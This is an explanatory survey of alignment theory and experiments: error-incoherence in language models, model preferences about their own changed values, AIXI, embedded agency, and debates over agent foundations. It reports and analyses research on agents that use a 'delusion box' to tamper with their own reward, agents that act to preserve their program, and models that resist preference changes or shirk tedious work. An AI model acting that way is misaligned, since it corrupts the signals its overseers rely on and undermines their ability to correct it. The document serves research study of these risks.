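"The Hot Mess of AI" divides a model's error into bias, like that of a clock that is always ten minutes fast, and variance, like that of a clock that is fast one day and slow the next. It defines *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes average out to the right answer. Each model generally answered each question at least 30 times. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen 3 family, and the tasks included science questions, programming problems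 and questionnaires about AI safety.

The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. This might be because hard questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but substantially more incoherent. However, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, so the comparison doesn't show that extra reasoning causes incoherence. Perhaps a model that happens to reason for a long time does so because it is already struggling with the question.

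Model size had mixed effects on incoherence. Larger Qwen 3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were about as incoherent as smaller models or more so, although this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, as if they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. On the limit test, then, larger models aren't reliably closer to an agent that pursues one goal consistently.

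A ratio of this kind can rise even when a model's bias and variance both fall. Suppose the right answer to a question is 1. One model's answers average 0.6 and have a variance of 0.04. Its squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16 and its total error is 0.20, so its error-incoherence is 0.04/0.20 = 20%. A better model's answers average 0.9 and have a variance of 0.03. Its squared bias is 0.01 and its total error is 0.04, so its error-incoherence is 0.03/0.04 = 75%. The second model has a fifth of the first model's error and less variance, but it is rated far more incoherent.

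A critique on the forum LessWrong built on this point, since readers who hear that larger models are "more incoherent" will naturally suppose that the models are becoming more erratic. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the "hot mess" theory in 2023 and worked on the new measurements, defends the ratio as an answer to a different question, namely what kind of failure to expect when a capable model does fail. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have less error and more error-incoherence, and they see this as an advantage because it lets them compare models of very different ability.

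The ratio is suitable for describing the failures that remain, but someone deciding whether to trust a model with a power station also needs to know how many failures there are and how bad they could be. On the hardest questions, the ratio rose with model size because bias shrank faster than variance, which is much less alarming than the rise alone suggests.

Error-incoherence depends on how people use a model. Averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to a quarter and leaves the bias unchanged. For the better model above, the variance falls to 0.0075 and the error-incoherence to 0.0075/0.0175, or about 43%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that variance falls in this way. They note that averaging is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, because it usually can't undo its first attempt.

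It is also hard to infer a model's goals from either the bias or the variance in its errors. A model that always gives the wrong date for a battle has a large bias, but it has probably just learned the wrong date. An agent that is indifferent between two routes to its goal may vary a lot in what it does. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers, where they think the training objective was close to what people wanted. They warn that where developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. Their evidence that failures will look more like industrial accidents than like determined pursuit of a bad goal therefore doesn't cover such cases, which are the ones that worry people most.

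### Consistent choices and motives

A professional taster can rank fifty wines consistently without wanting to drink any of them. A utility function fitted to the taster's comparisons would predict new comparisons very well, but it wouldn't help predict which bottle the taster takes home. The utility theorem applies whether or not the comparisons guide choices. Omohundro's prediction that an AI will resist being switched off also requires that the same utilities guide what the AI decides to do.

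The evidence on this point is still thin. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower utilities to futures in which their own preferences had changed, especially their stronger preferences. They add that this doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes. The tedium experiments come closer to measuring behaviour, because the models did less of the tedious work. An AI that assigns its own tasks could act on preferences like these even if it never worked harder for a reward.

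It would be more convincing to alter a model's utilities and check whether its behavior changes to match. Buchanan and Foster did this on a small scale by training Llama 3.1 8B to choose portfolios as if its β were 0.0045. On menus it had not seen, its choices implied a β of 0.00456. But these were still portfolio menus. The evidence would be stronger if a model trained this way also became more cautious about recommending insurance or running untested code.

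None of these studies includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026. If the trends in paired choices continue, newer models will probably have even fewer cycles. Fewer cycles alone wouldn't show that their utilities had begun to work as motives, because utilities already predicted more than 90% of choices in the seven models that ignored their preferred rewards.

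## AIXI and the use of unlimited agents in alignment research

The experiments on language models look for signs of an ideal agent in existing systems. Alignment theorists have also started from the ideal, writing down a complete agent with no limits and asking what it would do. They most often discuss AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes Hutter's framework as "today's best understanding of machine (super) intelligence in the limit".

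### The formula

AIXI deals with its environment in steps. At step k it sends out an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, which is a number. This continues until a final step m. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its rule for choosing an action as

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−length of q)

where the last sum covers every program q that would output the observations and rewards o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ if it received the actions a₁ … aₘ.

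The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum is the universal prior's weight for a whole history, except that the programs now take the agent's actions as input. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the final step, though some versions have no final step and give later rewards less weight. The alternating sums and maxima to the left are a search through possible futures, much like the search needed to play perfect chess. Each maximum picks AIXI's best action at some future step, and each sum averages over what the environment might send back.

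Suppose a machine has two buttons and AIXI has three presses left. Only two programs fit the history so far. Under both, the left button pays 0.5. The right button pays 1 under an 11-bit program and nothing under a 10-bit program, which has twice the weight. Pressing left three times earns 1.5 either way, so its value is

1.5 × (2^−11 + 2^−10) = 4.5 × 2^−11.

If AIXI presses right first, it finds out which program it is dealing with. It can then earn 3 in total under the 11-bit program by staying with the right button, or 1 under the 10-bit program by switching to the left. The value is

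3 × 2^−11 + 1 × 2^−10 = 5 × 2^−11,

so AIXI tries the right button, although that button is probably worthless. With one press left it would choose the left button, because it would have no time to use what it learned. Nobody has to program AIXI to explore, since the formula already counts the value of information.

AIXI combines the universal prior with expected utility maximization, using reward as the utility, and it needs unlimited computation for both. With two actions and two possible responses at each step, planning a hundred steps ahead involves about 10^60 branches, and for each branch AIXI must determine which of infinitely many programs would produce it.

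The formula also puts AIXI outside the world it acts on. Its actions enter each program as free inputs, and nothing a program does can change how AIXI chooses its next action. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" and compare them to a boy called Alexei playing a video game. Alexei affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen. He is clever enough to hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

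### The case for unbounded analysis

*Unbounded analysis* means working out what a program would do with more computing power than any physical computer could have. Alignment researchers who recommend it argue that any program that works on a real computer would also work on an unlimited one, so a problem that can't be solved with unlimited computing power can't be solved with less. They conclude that if you can't describe even an unlimited solution, you don't yet understand what the program has to do.

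They illustrate this with an essay that Edgar Allan Poe published in 1836 about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. Poe correctly concluded that a person was inside. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess position does not determine the next move. Poe had noticed that possible games branch, but he did not think of searching the branches. Shannon's description of perfect play cleared up that confusion, although Deep Blue's victory came 47 years later and required several more inventions.

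The argument is sound, but it shows only that anyone with a practical solution also has one that works with unlimited computing power, not that the unlimited case is the best place to start. Engineers built language models by training networks on text, without first describing an ideal writer, and they still can't fully explain how the networks work. A defender of unbounded analysis could answer that this lack of understanding is what makes those systems worrying. That seems fair, but it is an argument for understanding systems, and there may be ways to do that without unbounded analysis.

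AIXI appeals to alignment researchers because Hutter specified it completely. People had long worried about machines that pursue the wrong goal, but the worry was hard to state precisely. Hutter's formula defines AIXI's goal exactly. AIXI maximizes the numbers that arrive on its reward channel, regardless of what its designers hoped they would measure.

The same researchers admit that nobody can run an unbounded program, so mistakes in it are more likely to go unnoticed. They also warn against simplifying away the hard part of a problem. Suppose we want to know how an agent could safely build a successor that keeps its goals. We could assume that the agent simulates the successor exactly and approves it if the results are good. But an agent needs more memory than its successor to do this, so it could approve only successors weaker than itself. This leaves out the interesting case, where the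 successor is cleverer than its designer and the designer can't foresee its exact actions.

The removed-task test is designed to detect this fault. The task is to decide whether to trust something you can't predict, but exact simulation makes it predictable, which removes the task. The researchers usefully suggest turning the omission into a new requirement that the next model must approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. They add that if a paper was very easy to write, it probably left out the hard part.

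A theorist can also hide the hard part in an undefined term. Suppose someone worries that an agent might damage its own hardware, and proposes that it should maximize

(expected reward) + R,

where R stands for the value of all the effects that its actions have on itself. Without a method for calculating R, the formula only names the problem. The removed-task test can miss this fault, because the task still appears in the model. A better check is to ask for a program that would run on an unlimited computer. Shannon could have supplied one for "the best move", but nobody could write one for R.

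### Agents inside their world

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. Real agents are like Emmy and have several problems that Alexei doesn't.

Conditionalization requires a list of hypotheses that each describe the world completely. Emmy is smaller than her world and can't store even one such hypothesis, so the true one is never on her list. Demski and Garrabrant point out that many theoretical guarantees therefore fail. The loss bound for mixtures still holds, but it doesn't ensure that the best hypothesis on her list is good, and it applies only to her predictions, not to her actions.

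Emmy also has to reason about herself. Suppose she can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $10, then P(take $5) = 0, and calculating the expected value of taking the $5 requires dividing zero by zero, so she can't compare the two options.

Using logic instead of probability can make things worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", with x greater than y. If it finds one it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. We would expect it to take the $10. Now consider this sentence:

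S: "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0."

If S had a proof, the program would find it and take the $5. S would then be true, because its first half would be correct and its second half would be about something that never happens, which ordinary logic counts as true. So a proof of S would make S true, and the program can prove this about itself. Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 showing that any sentence with this property has a proof. Given enough time, the program therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5, so letting it think longer doesn't help.

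AIXI can't make this mistake. It feeds each possible action into its programs and reads off the results, without reasoning about which action it will take. This is convenient for modeling how an agent learns about an unfamiliar environment, but it leaves out the problem of how an agent chooses when it is part of the environment.

Finally, Emmy is made of the same material as everything around her, so the world can change her, and she can change herself. The standard example is a robot that drops an anvil on its own computer. Suppose the robot runs an approximation to AIXI and can earn 1 point now by dropping the anvil, or 0.5 by leaving it alone. It expects 0.5 points at each of the next 99 steps. If it assumes that it will go on acting as before, it values dropping the anvil at 1 + 49.5 = 50.5 and leaving it at 50. It therefore drops the anvil, which destroys the computer, and earns only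 1 point.

The anvil example is slightly unfair to AIXI, because AIXI's programs include some in which every reward after the anvil falls is zero. It could come to believe one of these, for instance if smaller knocks had already reduced its reward. But it has never experienced its own destruction, so its evidence can only be indirect. No program can represent an anvil that leaves the robot running but makes it choose badly, because the formula assumes that the best possible choices will follow.

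### Agents that control their own inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau partly removed the separation between AIXI and its environment. They first gave the agent a *delusion box*, a device that can replace the environment's output with anything the agent chooses. The box represents the many ways a capable machine might tamper with its own sensors or reward.

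An agent that maximizes reward will use the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be its credence that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it could earn honestly if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least P. Working honestly is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that it would earn the maximum if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when P exceeds Pr + (1 − P), which means

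P > 1/(2 − r).

The agent needs no more than two-thirds confidence that the box exists if honest work earns 0.5, but it may need 91% confidence if honest work earns 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be as confident as necessary.

The paper considers three other agents. One that wants to reach a goal it recognizes by observation will use the box to feed itself observations of success. One that wants to predict its inputs correctly will make them monotonous. Only an agent that wants to learn about its environment leaves the box alone most of the time, because it has nothing to learn from signals it wrote itself.

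Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. They examined a simple case in which the program can only stay as it is or turn into a "simpleton" that always sets the box to give zero. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step while its original program survives and 0 otherwise. Maximizing reward is then the same as keeping the program intact, so the agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. Omohundro reached a similar conclusion about a chess-playing robot from a much looser argument.

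Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems, and their agent's program still runs on an infinitely fast computer outside the world. But their argument about the box hardly depends on that unlimited power. It requires only that an agent finds the box, understands it, and chooses its actions for the sake of the signal, so it should also apply to limited agents that do these things. AIXI chooses its actions for the sake of reward by definition, but it is much less clear that systems trained with rewards do. The language models that Zhou and Ackerman tested worked no harder for outcomes that they ranked highly.

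### Wyeth's defence

Cole Wyeth once announced rebuttals to nearly all criticisms of AIXI, but later called this claim a drastic overstatement. Wyeth now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly correct but too informal to be very useful, and has answered them one at a time.

Wyeth answers the complaint that AIXI ignores limits on computation by arguing that practical approximations have to deal with those limits anyway, and that AIXI remains valuable as a "limit point". Nobody knows what form future reasoners will take, so a theory tied to one way of saving computation may soon be out of date. This argument is reasonable but incomplete. The universal prior is a singular limit for some properties, including the ability to learn every computable sequence, and AIXI inherits that problem, so it can serve as a limit point for some questions but mislead us about others.

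Wyeth agrees with critics that AIXI stands outside its world but expects some "embarrassingly small modification" to fix most of the resulting problems. Humans managed for thousands of years while believing that their minds were separate from their bodies. Evolution seems to have patched the problem with mechanisms like pain, which teaches animals to avoid injury long before they understand what brains do. Many people also expect language models to reach human-level intelligence, although nothing in their standard training seems to address the problem.

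This is a good reply to the anvil problem. It is weaker for self-modification, because animals learn from pain to avoid damage, but pain is no guide to redesigning a brain, which our ancestors never had to do.

The alignment researcher Nate Soares raised a different case, in which AIXI must bargain with someone who can read its program. AIXI might need to commit itself visibly by running one internal calculation instead of another, but it does not represent its calculations as part of the world. Wyeth thinks such situations almost never arise and that people would handle them badly too. If a doctor would treat a patient only if a brain scan showed a particular result, the patient could do little more than try to think certain kinds of thoughts. Wyeth suggests giving an approximation to AIXI similar control over its attention by treating some of its computations as actions it can choose and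 observe. That might be enough for human-level performance, but the inner part that chooses would still be outside the world.

Wyeth argues more generally that critics should study AIXI's failures precisely instead of abandoning it. Computational complexity theorists have often proved theorems about the obstacles they faced. If AIXI is the best model of superintelligence in a restricted setting, knowing exactly where it fails should help explain when alignment problems arise.

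Wyeth concedes that the original AIXI "has nothing to say about" self-improvement, but doesn't regard this as fatal, because building even a modestly superhuman system that shares human values is a separate problem that comes first. That defence may be harder to maintain now that AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors.

### Versions of AIXI that predict themselves

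Several results from 2025 follow Wyeth's advice. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examined the most obvious repair, which they call "joint AIXI". The agent uses the universal prior to predict its actions and observations as a single sequence, rather than treating its actions as free inputs.

They proved that this can fail in a very easy environment, which simply sends each action back to the agent. An adversary can choose a sequence of actions for which the probability that joint AIXI gives to the environment's responses shrinks towards zero. A person would notice after a few steps that the responses were copies. Ordinary AIXI also learns to predict them, because its mixture includes the copying environment as a hypothesis.

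The failure depends on how the universal prior is scaled. If the prior is rescaled to give ordinary probabilities, joint AIXI's predictions converge on the truth in every computable deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether this extends to environments that involve chance, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose the sequence of actions on which the unscaled version fails. The informal criticism that such an agent would obviously fail was therefore partly right, but it took the mathematics to find the reason.

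A more ambitious repair addresses AIXI's inability to consider a world that contains AIXI, which arises because AIXI is uncomputable but all its hypotheses are computable. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) solved this problem in 2015 with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. The oracle can avoid contradictions by answering some questions at random. For example, a program could ask whether it will output 1 and then do the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answers.

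An agent with such an oracle can include itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this version, partly because a computer can approximate one reflective oracle in the limit. Nobody has shown that the exact actions of the original AIXI can be approximated in this way. As with the judge of programs, however, nobody can tell from a guarantee in the limit when to stop computing. Wyeth and Hutter also call the agent's unlimited computation a serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

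Another variant, Self-AIXI, plans only its next action and predicts the actions it will take after that. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people may plan in a similar way, since they make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following. It proves that reflective oracles provide a set of strategies and environments in which Self-AIXI's assumptions hold.

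The most developed version is in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter (2025). Its agent has beliefs about whole "universes", each of which contains the agent itself. The agent also assigns some probability to the universe, itself included, ceasing to exist, a possibility that AIXI's formula has no direct way to express.

The main difficulty for Meulemans and colleagues was that agents who predict each other easily end up in a loop. Suppose two players each list the strategies the other might use and work out a best response. One player's best response may not be on the other's list. Adding it changes the other player's beliefs, and so the other player's best response, which may now be missing from the first player's list. Meulemans and colleagues proved that, with a reflective oracle, a universe containing their agents is always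 among the hypotheses those agents consider. The agents' predictions of each other therefore converge on the truth, and each agent eventually plays close to a best response to its own beliefs.

Putting the agent inside its world can change what it does. Suppose two copies of an agent play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its action as a free input will defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the other does. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice. If it thinks the copy will match its choice with probability p, its expected score is 3p for cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p for defecting. It should cooperate whenever p exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

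Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence in this way, and the theorems can't settle that. They do show that AIXI's separation from its world fails the irrelevance test when similar agents deal with each other. This matters because companies often run many copies of the same model.

In 2023, Elliot Catt and others conjectured that Self-AIXI would learn to act as well as possible, except perhaps with some exotic sets of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues also proved that an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to learn this even with a universal prior, for some choices of machine and environment. Their proof builds on earlier work about "dogmatic" priors, which discourage an agent from trying actions that would show its beliefs to be wrong. The choice of machine therefore matters more for an agent than for a predictor,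 because a predictor sees the next digit whatever it believes, while an agent may never see the results of actions it avoids.

*From AGI to ASI* describes this work as addressing AIXI's inability to think of itself as part of the world or to consider other agents like itself. That is right about what the agent can represent. The work is also progress by the correction test, because theorists replaced a false assumption with a more realistic one and learned which conclusions changed. But these agents still have unlimited computation. They aren't smaller than their worlds the way Emmy is, and the theorems don't explain how an agent should judge a successor it can't predict.

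### Whether there is a theory to find

All this work assumes that intelligence has a fairly simple theory. In September 2018 (according to *Something like realism about rationality*), the AI researcher Richard Ngo named this assumption "realism about rationality" and argued against it. He compared momentum, which physicists can define with an exact equation and prove things about, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is just as important to biology, but nobody can write a short equation for an animal's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings. Realists expect intelligence to be like momentum, whereas Ngo thought it was more like fitness.

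Ngo didn't count AIXI as a counterexample, even though its formula fits on one line, for the same reason that physics isn't a simple and powerful theory of biology. Calculating the motion of every particle in a rabbit could in principle predict its behavior, but wouldn't explain much about rabbits. The comparison seems apt for questions about how agents find good hypotheses and plans, since AIXI considers all of them. It is less apt for questions like those about the delusion box, where the formula gives a short and informative answer.

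Abram Demski, replying to Ngo, shared Ngo's doubt that the limit of perfect rationality deserved so much attention, but denied that MIRI's research was mainly about that limit. Logical induction, for example, concerns reasoners who haven't yet worked everything out. Demski described the strategy as starting with idealized rationality and trying to "drag it down to Earth". This starting point is why reflective oracles still need infinite computing power and logical induction needs an enormous amount.

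Ngo answered that this strategy won't get far if the starting point is incoherent. If AIXI isn't worth studying, a version of it with limits on time and program length probably isn't either. Demski agreed about the limited version, which seemed like forcing "an uncomputable peg into a computable hole", but thought that probability and expected value had already proved useful in statistics and everyday decisions. Setting a time limit on AIXI cuts its search short, while logical induction addresses the question of what a reasoner should believe before the search is finished, which doesn't arise for AIXI.

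### Whether such models must make predictions

The argument resumed in August 2025, when Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, tried to explain why researchers in this field don't run experiments. Altair wants to understand real agents, but works by reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems. The powerful agents that matter most don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build as an experiment, and Altair thinks existing models don't display the phenomenon in question. The closest comparison is the theory of computation, in which people worked out much of what computers can and can't do before anyone had built one.

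An anonymous commenter objected that for every simple mathematical model that captures a complicated system, a great many similar-looking models don't, and only testing them against real systems can tell them apart. The commenter added that agents are already available for study, since humans are partly agent-like and language models are easy to test. If a theory of agents applies to neither, it is hard to see why it should apply to the first dangerous AI. The commenter also suggested that computation may have been a lucky case, because many other notions that seem equally clear have never received a neat formal theory.

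Another commenter, aysja, defended the method with a list of ideas that came from thought and mathematics, including Galileo's account of relative motion, Einstein's thought experiments and Turing's machines. Most experiments fail too, so a high failure rate isn't an objection to theory in particular. The critic replied that many of those ideas survived because scientists later checked them against observations.

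Proof seems to be enough at some stages of the work, while others require observation. A theorem about Turing machines needs no experiment, but the claim that Turing machines can do everything a physical computer can is partly empirical, and every computer built since 1936 has supported it. Similarly, nobody needs an experiment to confirm that AIXI would use a delusion box, but only observation can show whether a trained system resembles AIXI in the relevant respect.

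Altair accepted much of this. Altair had not used "experiments" to mean all contact with reality, and expects a finished theory to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After three years of work there was no such theory, so there was nothing to test. This is a fair description of early research, but it means the prediction test can't yet count in the field's favour. Nate Showell, who compared the field to string theory, made the same complaint and asked to see any predictions it had produced.

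Wyeth offered an example of what Showell was asking for. Wyeth had thought of learning in terms of the universal prior, and so predicted that language models, without further training, would be fairly good at predicting the output of randomly chosen programs. Experiments apparently confirmed this. Wyeth called the evidence very loose, but the prediction could have failed, so the result is some evidence. However, Sterkenburg showed that any computable predictor approximates some universal prior, so the result supports the claim that these models prefer simple patterns more than it supports the ideal. Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models is probably a better example, because it specifies what one should be able to extract from a competent agent, and they tried the extraction on agents they had trained.

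Ngo later reported in the same discussion having changed sides, and now endorses something very close to the realism that the 2018 essay attacked. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo claims that the principles of agency are "scale-free" and that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can therefore improve technical work on alignment. If the same principles govern companies, governments and machines, researchers can test a theory of agency on existing organizations, which, unlike AIXI, are smaller than their worlds and consist of parts that can change.
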